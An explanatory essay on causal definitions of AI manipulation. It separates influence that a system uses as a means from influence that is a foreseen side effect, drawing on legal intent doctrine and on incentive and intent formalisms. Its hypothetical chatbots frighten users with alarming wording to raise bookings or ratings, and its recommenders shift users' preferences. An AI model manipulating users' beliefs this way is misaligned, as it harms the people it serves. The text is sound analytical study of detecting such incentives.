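# Influence as a means or as a foreseen side effect in formal definitions of AI manipulation

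## What separates influence as a means from influence as a side effect?

A chatbot or recommender can change what its users believe, prefer, feel or do, and *influence* here means any such change that an AI system's actions cause. Researchers who define AI manipulation have to decide which influences could count as manipulation, and several use a causal test. The test depends on the system's *objective*, which is the quantity that the researcher models the system as trying to increase. An influence is a *means* if the system's action raises the objective through that influence. It is a *foreseen side effect* if the system's model predicts it but it does not help raise the objective. Under these causal definitions, the system intends the means but not the side effect, so only the means can be manipulation. Lawyers and moral philosophers drew much the same distinction for people long before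 anyone applied it to software.

### Two chatbots and one belief

A hypothetical health chatbot answers questions about a symptom and can use either plain or alarming wording. Of every 100 users, 20 come to believe that the symptom is dangerous whichever wording they read, 40 come to believe it only if they read the alarming wording, and 40 do not believe it in either case. Every user who believes it books a consultation, and nobody else does.

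Users also rate the conversation, in the same proportions as for belief. Of 100 users, 20 give a good rating after either wording, 40 only after the alarming wording, and 40 after neither. However, the ratings depend on how vivid the wording is, not on what the user believes about the symptom. How a user's rating responds to the wording is also unrelated to how their belief responds. Of the 40 users whose belief depends on the wording, 16 also have a rating that depends on it, the same 40 per cent as among all users.

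Now suppose that there are two versions. Chatbot 1 earns a point for every booking and chatbot 2 earns a point for every good rating. ("Earns" is shorthand: the developers train each version to make its points go up.)

| | Chatbot 1 (bookings) | Chatbot 2 (good ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Average points per user, plain wording | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average points per user, alarming wording | 0.6 | 0.6 |
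| Users who believe the symptom is dangerous, plain wording | 20% | 20% |
| Users who believe the symptom is dangerous, alarming wording | 60% | 60% |

Both chatbots choose the alarming wording, and both raise the share of worried users by 40 percentage points. If a nurse met every user straight after the conversation and persuaded them that the symptom was harmless, chatbot 1 would lose all its bookings, and the alarming wording would no longer bring in extra ones. Chatbot 2's ratings would stay the same because they never depended on the belief. The changed belief is therefore a means for chatbot 1 and a side effect for chatbot 2.

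The label "means" or "side effect" applies to a particular influence, not to a whole system. Giving a good rating is a behaviour, so chatbot 2 also influences people in pursuit of its objective. The vivid wording may well work by making users feel, for example, that the chatbot is taking them seriously, and that feeling would then be a means for chatbot 2. The extra good ratings that chatbot 1 collects are a side effect of its pursuit of bookings.

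### Accidental, foreseen and intended influence

Early in its training, chatbot 2 might pick its wording at random to find out what earns ratings. Some users would be worried by the alarming version, but this influence would be accidental. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) call exploratory behaviour of this kind accidental, even where the objective rewards it, because the system does not engage in it consistently. An influence can also be accidental because the system's model does not predict it. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, makes foresight a condition of intent, so unforeseen results do not count as intended, however much harm they do.

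If the model predicts the influence, the next question is whether the system acted in order to bring it about. Criminal lawyers use two notions of intent that give different answers. *Direct intent* covers a person's ends and the means to them. *Oblique intent*, or indirect intent, also covers side effects that the person saw as almost certain. The terms go back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he called a consequence directly intentional when the prospect of it was a link in the chain of causes that moved the person to act. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have adapted, makes a similar distinction. A person acts "purposely" if the result is their "conscious object", and "knowingly" if they are aware that it is "practically certain".

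A person can intend something as a means without wanting it for its own sake. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which the defendant had bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court found that the defendant intended to corrupt a public official, since the bribe was a step in the plan. By contrast, a dental patient directly intends an extraction to prevent future toothache, but intends the pain only obliquely because it contributes nothing to that end.

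The law needs the wider notion of intent for cases like one Ashton takes from the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law, in which someone bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance. The explosion is a means, but the passengers' deaths are a side effect, since the insurer would pay for the aircraft even if everyone survived. If the law recognised only direct intent, the bomber could deny having intended to kill. English courts deal with such cases through a test of near certainty, which Lord Steyn summed up in the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998) as "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". The appeal was brought by a father who had killed his baby son by throwing him on to a hard surface. The trial judge had told the jury that awareness of a "substantial risk" of serious injury was enough for murder. The Lords held that this threshold was too low and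 replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn also warned that "intent" need not have the same meaning throughout the criminal law.

Causal definitions of intent for AI systems mostly keep to direct intent. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate their own definition with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. On their account Bob did not intend to destroy the car. The example has the same structure as the aircraft bomb, and the verdict is easier to accept mainly because the loss is a car. (Moral philosophers argue over a related principle, the doctrine of double effect, on which a harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible where the same harm used as a means is not.)

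The choice between the two notions also changes how much probability matters. An outcome can be directly intended however unlikely it is. Ashton gives the example of an assassin who fires from very far away, expects to miss, and still intends the death if the shot hits. Likewise, Chatbot 1 would directly intend the change of belief even if the alarming wording worked on only one user in a thousand.

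With any single user, chatbot 2's alarming wording has a 40 per cent chance of creating a belief that the plain wording would not have created, which is far from virtual certainty. Ashton also counts a side effect as obliquely intended if it is nearly certain once the actor's plan succeeds, as deaths are once an unreliable bomb does go off. Chatbot 2's influence does not meet this test either, because a user who gives a good rating is no likelier than others to have changed belief. Judged one conversation at a time, the influence looks more like recklessness, which the *Model Penal Code* defines as the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. But over ten conversations the chance that at least one user changes belief is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. A deployed chatbot holds a great many conversations, so whether its operators face a risk or a virtual certainty depends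 on whether one considers a single conversation or all of them together.

There are two reasons to consider oblique intent even when a definition of manipulation excludes it. First, Ashton expects algorithms to commit what would be crimes more often as a side effect of pursuing something else than by aiming at them. Second, Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), identifies a practical advantage, which is that its definition of oblique intent does not refer to the agent's utility function. To establish direct intent, an investigator has to know what the system was pursuing. Oblique intent may be easier to show, because it requires only that the system was pursuing something else and that its model predicted the effect.

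### Where this fits in the idea of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues sort existing notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward (or decreases its loss) during training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is the most contested of the four because it requires choosing a baseline to compare the affected person with. If the baseline is the person's initial state, every change counts as a harm, including what a reader learns from the news. Using the person as they would have been without the system requires deciding what "without" means, for example whether a recommender's absence leaves a random feed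 or no platform at all.

The distinction between means and side effects concerns incentives and intent. Both chatbots have an incentive to use alarming wording, but only chatbot 1 has an incentive to change the belief. Carroll and colleagues capture this difference by asking whether a path from the system's actions to its reward goes through the thing in question.

Intent requires both an incentive and a system that reliably acts on it. A system may fail to do so because of limited data, too little training or a learning process that settles on a mediocre solution. If chatbot 1 never tried the alarming wording during training, it might keep using plain wording indefinitely, and the incentive would lead to no influence. Conversely, a network with random initial settings could, with very low probability, behave in a highly manipulative way without any incentive.

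Influence used as a means is not necessarily manipulative. Some researchers propose to class all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object with the example of a system that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more. The system has an incentive to change what pupils believe and would be useless if it did not act on that incentive, yet pupils can meaningfully consent to the change. When a person knows about an influence, Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. Their objection seems sound, because a regulator would learn little from being told that a product manipulates people if the same were true of every effective tutor.

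The same applies to chatbot 1. The example doesn't specify whether the symptom is dangerous, whether users know that the chatbot earns points from bookings, or whether a consultation would do them good. A side effect is not necessarily harmless, either. Chatbot 2 leaves as many people worried as chatbot 1 does, and just as many of them book.

### Drawing the example as a causal model

Defining precisely what it means for an action to raise an objective "through" an influence requires a model of causes and effects. *Causality: A Brief Introduction* (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in explaining causation in terms of *interventions*, which are changes made to a system from outside. Turning on the sprinkler today will make the grass greener tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow has no effect on whether the sprinkler runs today, so the arrow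 in a cause-and-effect graph runs from the sprinkler to the grass.

The chatbot example can be drawn as a small graph. By convention, a square is a *decision node*, where the system chooses; a circle is a chance node, which the system does not set directly; and a diamond is a *utility node*, whose value the system tries to increase. The square here is "wording". One arrow leads from it to a circle, "belief", and another leads from "belief" to "booking". A separate arrow leads from "wording" directly to "rating". Two more circles represent the user's types. One points to "belief" and the other to "rating", and no arrow connects the two types. The arrows are the same for both chatbots, but the diamond is "booking" for chatbot 1 and "rating" for chatbot 2, and the other outcome is a circle in each case.

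A graph of this kind is a *causal influence diagram*. It becomes a *structural causal influence model* when the modeller adds a rule for every node except the decision, together with probabilities for the background factors. Here the background factors are the two types, with their shares of 20, 40 and 40 per cent, and the rules are as follows:

- belief = yes, if the user is of the type that believes after either wording, or is of the type that believes only after alarming wording and the wording is alarming; otherwise no;
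- booking = 1 if belief = yes, otherwise 0;
- rating = 1 if the user is of the type that rates well after either wording, or is of the type that rates well only after alarming wording and the wording is alarming; otherwise 0.

An intervention replaces one of these rules and leaves the others unchanged. The nurse in the earlier example replaces the rule for belief with the constant "no". Average bookings then fall to 0 under both wordings, while average ratings remain at 0.2 and 0.6.

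The model also supplies *"what if" values*. The "what if" value of belief under alarming wording is what a given user would believe after reading that wording, whatever the user in fact read. A user whose belief depends on the wording has the value "no" for plain wording and "yes" for alarming wording. Each type of user corresponds to one pair of these values, and the example assumes that nobody would believe the plain wording but not the alarming one. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) also nests one "what if" inside another. In its example, a recommender chooses posts, which affect both a user's opinions and the user's clicks. The nested question is how often the user would click on the usual posts while holding the opinions that different posts would have produced. The causal tests of whether an influence was a means depend on questions of this form.

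The decision node has no rule until the system adopts a *policy*, which fixes its choice given what it observes. These chatbots observe nothing about the user in advance, so a policy is a probability p of using the alarming wording. *Expected utility* is the average value of the utility node under a policy. For either chatbot it equals 0.2 + 0.4p, which is highest when p = 1, so the optimal policy is always to use the alarming wording. If chatbot 1 could observe a user's belief type, it could use the alarming wording only with the 40 per cent of users for whom it makes a difference and still average 0.6 bookings per user. Everitt and colleagues note that a model with a single decision is adequate for supervised learning and for the choice of a whole policy in a task with many steps.

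An influence is a means only if it lies on a route from the square (the system's decision) to the diamond (its objective). A system may benefit from controlling something it cannot affect, like the gardener described by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, who would like to control the weather but cannot because no arrow runs from the sprinkler to the weather. A system can also change something without using that change as a means, as chatbot 2 does with beliefs.

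The verdict on chatbot 2 therefore depends on the diagram having no arrow from "belief" to "rating". If worried users were grateful for the warning and rated the conversation more highly, the arrow would exist and the belief would be partly a means. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowledge of the causal relationships, and add that these often follow from the design of the system and its objective. The link between a booking and a point does, but whether worry improves ratings depends on how users react, which the design doesn't specify.

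### A model of the world or a model of the system's beliefs

So far the drawing could represent either the world as it is or the agent's own picture of the world. Ward and colleagues distinguish the two, and regard the agent's picture as the standard choice for judging intent and the model of the world as more useful for inferring intentions from behaviour. The two differ in a well-known example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Running over the pedestrian kills the uncle in the world, but in Louis's picture they are separate people, so Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

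English law judges foresight by what the defendant actually foresaw. In a 1961 case the House of Lords attributed to a defendant the foresight that a reasonable person would have had, but Parliament reversed this in 1967. Ashton likewise judges foresight by the agent's own causal model, and sees this as an opportunity because investigators can inspect an algorithm in a way that they cannot inspect a human mind. But the algorithm may contain no explicit prediction. Some reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards, learn which actions earn rewards without modelling what those actions cause. Carroll and colleagues add that a system may not use the same concepts as people do, and may have nothing that corresponds to a belief as distinct from a preference.

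Chatbot 1 could easily be such a system. Suppose it has learned only that alarming wording leads to bookings. In a model of the world, the wording changes users' beliefs and those beliefs lead to bookings, so the beliefs are a means. The chatbot's own model links wording directly to bookings and doesn't include beliefs. Under that model, the influence is accidental rather than a foreseen side effect, even though it produces all the additional bookings.

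## How do causal definitions decide that an influence was a means?

An investigator can model either the world or the system's beliefs about it, and in both cases uses a comparison to test whether an influence was a means. One test keeps the system's actual action but removes the influence, to see whether the system does worse on its objective. The other replaces the action with a different one but supplies the influence anyway, to see whether the system still had a reason to act as it did. Both tests give the same result for chatbots 1 and 2, but their results differ once the payments are less simple.

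U(a) is the system's utility when it takes action a. U(a; X←b) is its utility when it takes action a but the variable X has the value that action b would have given it. E[…] is the average over users. For example, U(alarming; belief←plain) is the utility from a user who reads the alarming wording but believes what the plain wording would have led them to believe. The calculations below assume that each chatbot's own model matches the diagram.

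### Taking the influence away

Everitt and colleagues call their version an *instrumental control incentive*. There is one on a variable X if, for every optimal action a, there is an alternative action b for which

E[U(a; X←b)] ≠ E[U(a)].

If the system observes something before it acts, both averages are conditional on what it observes. The published formula leaves the choice of b implicit. An earlier version of the work, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), makes it explicit by requiring that, under every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some situation that can arise and some alternative decision.

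Chatbot 1 has one optimal action, the alarming wording, which averages 0.6 bookings per user. If every user kept the belief that the plain wording would have given them, the 40 in 100 whose belief depends on the wording would not book, and the average would fall to 0.2. Because the two averages differ, chatbot 1 has an instrumental control incentive on the belief. For chatbot 2, both averages are 0.6 because the ratings never depended on the belief, so it has no such incentive. Statisticians call the difference between the two averages a mediated effect, or natural indirect effect. It is 0.4 for chatbot 1 and zero for chatbot 2.

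This definition replaced a looser one that also counted variables the system would gain from controlling but cannot affect. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess opponent's immediate resignation. In the newer formula, X can take only the values that the system's decision could give it. The formula also excludes side effects, including those that all optimal policies share.

However, the formula requires only that the two values differ ("≠"), so an instrumental control incentive can exist on an influence that lowers the system's score. Suppose that the developers of chatbot 2 deduct a tenth of a point for every user who ends up worried. The alarming wording now averages 0.6 − 0.06 = 0.54, still far better than the 0.18 from the plain wording. If the alarming wording produced the plain wording's beliefs instead, it would average 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.58. These two averages for the alarming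 wording differ, so there is an incentive on the belief, even though the chatbot would score higher without the added worry. Using this definition to find means therefore requires checking the direction of the difference as well as its existence.

### Supplying the influence for free

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have acted differently had the action made no difference to that outcome. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so one can calculate what it would have done instead.

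Taken literally, this rule fails when an agent has more than one reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who plants a bomb at a table where two people will have lunch and gains 50 points from each death. If either victim were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so the rule implies that he intends neither death.

Their definition deals with this by considering sets of variables. An agent *intends to affect* X by doing a if X belongs to some set Y such that

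E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(b; Y←a)]

for the best alternative action b, and no smaller part of Y satisfies the same inequality. In words, once everything in Y has the value that a would have given it, some other action does at least as well, and the agent has no further reason to choose a. For the bomber, the two deaths together pass this test and neither passes alone, so he intends both.

The requirement that no smaller part of Y passes is called *minimality*, and it keeps side effects out. Ward and colleagues retain it in their definition, and their case of Bob's garage fire shows how it works. Suppose that the insurance payout is worth 10 points to Bob and the garage 4, so that the fire brings him 6 points and leaving the garage alone brings him none. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still bring him nothing, so the car fails the test. If the insurer were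 going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would bring him 10, so the payout passes. The payout and the car together also pass, but minimality rules out the pair because the payout passes without the car. The calculation is the same even if Bob is completely certain that the car will burn.

The same reasoning applies to the chatbots. If users read the plain wording but had the beliefs that the alarming wording produces, chatbot 1's average would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The plain wording would then do as well as the alarming wording, so chatbot 1 intends to affect the belief. The same change would leave chatbot 2's average at 0.2. Also setting the rating to what the alarming wording produces would raise the average to 0.6, but setting the rating alone would do the same, so chatbot 2 does not intend to affect the belief.

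### Compared with what?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller specify a *reference set* of actions from which the best alternative is chosen. They introduce it because using every other available action sometimes gives odd results. In one of their examples, a philanthropist can pay for 5 schools and 4 clinics, pay for 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 point to him and running either programme subtracts 1 point, so he chooses the first programme for a total of 8.

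Suppose the comparison includes the second programme. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, he would switch to it and get 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 points. The schools alone therefore pass the test, so he does not intend to help the clinics, though he cares about them just as much. If the only comparison is with doing nothing, neither the schools (5 points) nor the clinics (4 points) are enough alone, but together they are worth 9. He then intends both, which is clearly the better answer.

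Comparing an action only with doing nothing can miss an intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who saves one person rather than two because saving two would ruin a pair of new shoes. If the action is compared only with doing nothing, this person counts as intending only the rescue. The intention to spare the shoes appears only if the reference set of alternatives includes saving both people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the actions that seem appropriate from various viewpoints, such as the cheapest action and the socially best one, and they accept that people may disagree about the choice.

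The choice of reference set could decide the verdict on a chatbot. Suppose chatbot 1 had a third wording, which offers a voucher and leads the same 40 users to book without worrying them. The voucher wording and the alarming wording both average 0.6. If the voucher wording is in the reference set, it does as well as the alarming wording without any outcomes being fixed. Minimality then leaves the set Y empty, so a chatbot that uses the alarming wording intends nothing under the definition. The instrumental control incentive on the belief also disappears, because one of the optimal policies does not work through the belief. This seems the wrong result for a definition of manipulation, since a harmless alternative makes the alarming wording harder to excuse. An investigator can avoid it by comparing the alarming wording only with the plain wording.

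### From variables to outcomes

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value that results. A surgeon who performs a risky operation on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition. An agent *intends to bring about* a particular value of X if it intends to affect X, considers that value possible given its action, and could not expect higher utility from any other value it considers possible. Chatbot 1 intends to bring about the belief that the symptom is dangerous, because users with that belief book and the others do not.

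Ward and colleagues find two faults in this second definition. It can imply that an agent intends something it cannot influence, and it can leave out the outcome that was actually the agent's reason. Both appear in their example of a recommender that gets points for watch time. Some users fall asleep with the app running, though nothing it recommends causes them to fall asleep. Because this outcome gives the recommender the most points, the 2018 definition implies that it intends people to "watch" only when they are asleep, and that it does not intend the ordinary viewing that its choice of videos causes.

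Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly anticipated the problem of requiring the best outcome. They say it is odd to claim that someone who buys a lottery ticket "intends" to win the top prize. They prefer "hopes" when the result depends largely on chance, and say that with hopes it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes. The first fault is harder to excuse. Of every 100 people who use chatbot 1, 20 would believe that the symptom is dangerous whichever wording they read, and the 2018 definition does not separate them from the 40 whom the wording persuades.

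The definition that Ward and colleagues put in its place works case by case. A *setting* is one complete assignment of values to the background factors, which in the chatbot example means one kind of user. An agent that follows policy π *intentionally causes* an outcome in a given setting if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome's variable belongs to some set Y, and for each variable in Y there is a list of settings in which to fix it. For the variable in question, the list includes the given setting.
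2. There is a reference policy ρ that does at least as well as π once the variables in Y have, in the listed settings only, the values that π would have given them: E[U(π)] ≤ E[U(ρ; Y←π in the listed settings)].
3. Neither the set Y nor any of the lists contains anything superfluous. If a smaller set or a shorter list would also satisfy the inequality, the larger one does not count.

For chatbot 1, π is "always use the alarming wording" and ρ is "always use the plain wording". Fixing the belief for the 40 users whose belief depends on the wording raises the plain wording's average from 0.2 to 0.6. If the list left out any of these users, the average would be below 0.6. Adding the 20 who believe it anyway, or the 40 who never do, would not change the average, so the third condition excludes them. Chatbot 1 therefore intentionally causes the belief in exactly the 40 users whose belief depends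 on the wording. For chatbot 2, fixing the belief leaves the plain wording's average at 0.2 whichever users are on the list.

This matches how people usually talk about intentions that depend on luck. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes a submarine misses the signal and enters a minefield by chance. The spy wanted that result but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever signal the spy sent.

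Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome, at least in the agent's own model. Roughly, a decision is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome occurred and would not have occurred under some other decision. It follows that an agent cannot intentionally cause anything it believes it cannot influence, which removes the first fault. The older notion of intending to affect a variable is a coarser version of theirs, in that an agent that intends to affect a variable intentionally causes that variable's value in at least one setting.

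### When a chatbot earns points for two things

Commercial systems rarely have a single measure of success. Suppose chatbot 3 earns w points for a booking and 1 − w points for a good rating, where w is between 0 and 1. As before, the plain wording averages 0.2 and the alarming wording 0.6.

If every user had the belief that the alarming wording would give them, the plain wording would average 0.6w + 0.2(1 − w), or 0.2 + 0.4w. This is less than 0.6, so fixing the belief alone does not pass the test. Fixing the rating alone gives 0.6 − 0.4w, which also falls short. Fixing both gives 0.6, so the smallest set that passes contains the belief and the rating, and chatbot 3 intends both.

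The argument works for any w above zero. If bookings contribute one per cent of the payment, fixing the belief raises the plain wording's average only from 0.2 to 0.204, but chatbot 3 still intends the belief, just as chatbot 1 does. Ward and colleagues' test gives only a yes or a no. The instrumental control incentive is also present for any w above zero, but the two sides of its formula differ by 0.4w, so anyone who knows the numbers can measure its strength. A regulator would probably want such a measure, because almost any system with a broad commercial objective gains at least slightly from almost any change in its users.

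The result for very small w holds only if using the alarming wording carries no penalty. Suppose that each use lowers chatbot 3's score by a hundredth of a point, perhaps because the longer text takes more computing, so that the alarming wording averages 0.59. Fixing the rating alone raises the plain wording's average to 0.6 − 0.4w, which is at least 0.59 whenever w is 0.025 or less. The rating is then a sufficient reason for the alarming wording, and minimality excludes the belief. The chatbot therefore intends the belief only when w is above 0.025, and otherwise the belief is a side effect, although nothing else about the chatbot or its users has changed. The instrumental control incentive is present in both cases.

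### Adding control and subtracting it

A stranger case arises when either of two results is enough for the full reward. Suppose, for simplicity, that the alarming wording always makes users worry, book and give a good rating, and that the plain wording produces none of these effects. Chatbot 4 earns 1 point if the user books or gives a good rating, and no extra point for both.

Chatbot 4 earns 1 with the alarming wording and 0 with the plain wording. If the user were going to believe that the symptom is dangerous anyway, they would book after the plain wording too, and chatbot 4 would earn 1 with either wording. The belief therefore passes Ward and colleagues' test, so chatbot 4 intends it. The rating passes for the same reason. However, a user who reads the alarming wording without becoming worried does not book but still gives a good rating. Chatbot 4 still earns 1 in that case, so there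 is no instrumental control incentive on the belief alone.

Both answers are defensible, because the belief would have been reason enough to choose the alarming wording, but chatbot 4 didn't need it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) extends the instrumental control incentive to sets of variables. With neither the belief nor the rating, chatbot 4 would earn nothing, so there is an incentive on the pair. The disagreement over the belief alone depends on the users being so uniform. With the original mix of users, chatbot 4 would average 0.84 with the alarming wording. If it used the alarming wording but the users' beliefs stayed as they are after the plain wording, it would average 0.68, since some users book without giving a good rating. In that population, therefore, there is an incentive on the belief.

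Carey also defines two kinds of intent that correspond to the two ways of making the comparison. Both apply when an agent chooses a over a worse alternative b, and both require a minimal set Z that contains the variable in question:

- *additive intent*: E[U(b; Z←a)] ≥ E[U(a)]. With control over Z added, the worse action would do as well as the better one.
- *subtractive intent*: E[U(a; Z←b)] ≤ E[U(b)]. With control over Z taken away, the better action would do no better than the worse one.

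Additive intent is essentially Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's intention to affect a variable. The main difference is that Carey requires it to hold against every alternative in the reference set, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require it to hold only against the best one. The two requirements are equivalent when there are only two wordings. Subtractive intent is new, and it is closer to the instrumental control incentive because it starts from the action the agent chose. An incentive requires only that removing the influence make some difference to utility, whereas subtractive intent requires that removing it eliminate the action's whole advantage over the alternative.

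The table shows the results of all three tests on the belief under six payment schemes, again for users whose belief and rating both depend on the wording.

| How the chatbot earns points | Instrumental control incentive on the belief alone | Additive intent | Subtractive intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a booking | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 for a good rating | no | no | no |
| 1 for a good rating, minus 0.1 if the user is worried | yes | no | no |
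| 1 for a booking or a good rating | no | yes | yes |
| ½ for a good rating, and another ½ if the same user books | yes | yes | no |
| 1 for a good rating, or ½ for a booking without one | no | no | yes |

In the fifth scheme, the belief adds half of the payment, but only when the rating is good. Removing the good rating is enough to reduce the chatbot's earnings to zero, so the minimal set for subtractive intent contains only the rating. In the sixth scheme, the belief is a backup. The good rating already earns the full point, so the belief adds nothing, but both must be removed before the alarming wording loses its whole advantage.

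Additive intent gives the most natural answers here. It includes the belief in the fifth scheme, where the belief earns points, and excludes it in the third, where the belief loses points. In the backup case, it would include the belief if users' ratings did sometimes fail, because the belief would then earn points in its own right. This addresses a possible objection to its answer on the backup, that a developer who knew ratings sometimes fail would value the bookings as insurance.

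### What the arrows alone can settle

All these calculations require numbers, but an investigator may have only a diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through that variable to a utility node. Ward and colleagues prove the same condition for intentionally causing an outcome, and Carey extends the result to additive and subtractive intent.

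One half of the theorem is *soundness*: if there is no such path, there is no incentive or intent, whatever the numbers are. The path can be missing in two places. If no arrows lead from the decision to the variable, the variable has the same value under every policy, so fixing it at the value it would have under one particular policy changes nothing. If no arrows lead from the variable to utility, fixing the variable may change it but can't change the utility. In both cases, any set that passes the test would also pass without the variable, so minimality excludes the variable. This shows, without a survey of users, that chatbot 2 has no incentive or intent to influence belief, provided the diagram is correct in having no arrow from belief to rating.

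The criterion is also *complete*, meaning that for every diagram that does contain such a path, some choice of numbers produces an incentive and intent. The proof constructs one by letting the decision be 0 or 1, making each variable along the path copy the one before it, and setting everything else to a constant. Utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1, and the whole benefit comes through the variable in question. A rule that used only the arrows therefore could not rule out an incentive or intent in more diagrams without sometimes being wrong.

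The criterion can only rule out intent. In the diagram for chatbot 4, a path runs from the wording through the belief to the payment, yet with uniform users there is no instrumental control incentive on the belief alone. The diagram for the scheme that deducts points for worry also has an arrow from belief to utility, but there is no intent. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive exists when the diagram permits one, and suggests that a proof might resemble the known result that connected variables in a causal graph are almost always statistically dependent. Even such a proof would not show how strong the incentive was.

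The theorems cover a single decision, whereas a conversation contains many. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens at 9-9. The choice of the second digit has an incentive to control what the lock registers only if the first digit is set to 9, because otherwise the second digit makes no difference. Whether a chatbot's last message uses a belief as a means may likewise depend on its earlier messages. The criterion can still rule out an incentive. If treating all the other decisions as ordinary chance nodes leaves no path from a given decision through the variable to utility, that decision has no incentive to control the variable under any policy for the rest.

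### The choice of variables

The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one person and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the person's death, and the collision stops the trolley, then whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If the model has a single variable for both, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the collision without the death.

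Chatbot 1's developers could likewise add a variable for fear. They could argue that the alarming wording frightens users, and that this fear makes them book and separately leads them to believe that the symptom is dangerous. In this diagram no path to the bookings passes through the belief, so the fear is the means and the belief is a side effect. The diagram is accurate only if frightened users would still book after a nurse had persuaded them that the symptom was harmless. In the original example they would not, so the diagram would be wrong.

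Leaving variables out can also be misleading. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a student who studies to get good grades and the job they will secure. She loses 1 point by studying, and the grades and the job are worth 10 points each. If the good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and she would have no reason to study. The grades therefore pass the test by themselves, and the minimality condition excludes the job from what she intends, even though the job would have been reason enough to study. Adding a separate variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring gives the expected answer that she intends both.

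Two accurate diagrams of the same software can lead to opposite conclusions about whether an influence was a means. Carey considers a program that learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the reward itself, the action produces it partly by changing the future state of the world, so that change can be a means. If the utility node is the estimate, which the program calculates from only the present state and the action, no path to utility passes through the future state, so the change is a side effect. The program behaves identically in both cases, and Carey points out that a harmful influence on the future state may be just as finely tuned to the reward when it is classed as a side effect.

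## Which definitions also count foreseen side effects?

Carey's example of the reward-estimating program shows that a developer can reclassify influence from a means to a side effect by drawing a different diagram of the same software. Definitions that also cover side effects are less vulnerable to this. They come from law, the philosophy of manipulation, and the same causal modelling work as the instrumental control incentive.

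### Impact incentives

Carey is concerned about recommenders that change people's preferences without gaining anything from the change. For example, the most persuasive videos may also be the ones users already most wanted to click on. A recommender rewarded for clicks would then show those videos only to get clicks, and the persuasion would be a side effect.

To cover such cases, Carey defines an *impact incentive*. It compares the values that a variable X takes under the system's optimal policies with those it takes under a baseline policy π′. The modeller chooses the baseline, a threshold c above zero, and a distance function δ, which measures how far apart two values of X are and equals zero when they are the same. There is an impact incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π, at least one setting of the background factors gives

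δ(X under π, X under π′) > c.

The published wording restricts X to variables that the decision does not affect. This is presumably a mistake, because such a variable could never differ from its baseline value.

Suppose the baseline policy is "always use the plain wording". Each chatbot has one optimal policy, which is to always use the alarming wording. The distance between the baseline and the optimal policy is 1 if a user would hold different beliefs under them and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 0.5. The distance is 1 for the 40 users in 100 whose belief depends on the wording, so both chatbots have an impact incentive on the belief. The way a chatbot earns points matters only because it determines which policy is optimal. The alarming wording is optimal under all six reward schemes compared earlier, so they all create an impact incentive.

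A diagram permits an instrumental control incentive only if a path runs from the decision through X to utility. An impact incentive requires a path from the decision to X and a path from the decision to utility, but these can be separate. Both are needed because X never departs from its baseline value if the decision cannot affect it, and every policy, including the baseline, is optimal if the decision cannot affect utility. Chatbot 2's diagram meets this criterion because it has arrows from the wording to both the belief and the rating. Both diagrams of the reward-estimating program also meet it, because the program's action changes the future state in each.

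The definition still leaves out some side effects. Suppose chatbot 2 could use a friendly wording that earned as many good ratings as the alarming one but left users believing what they would have believed after the plain wording. One of its optimal policies would then have no impact on belief, so there would be no impact incentive, even if the chatbot kept using the alarming wording. If the friendly wording averaged 0.59 instead of 0.6, the incentive would return. An impact incentive can also exist on an influence that the system does not foresee, because Carey assesses incentives in a model of the world and uses a model of the agent's beliefs only to assess intent.

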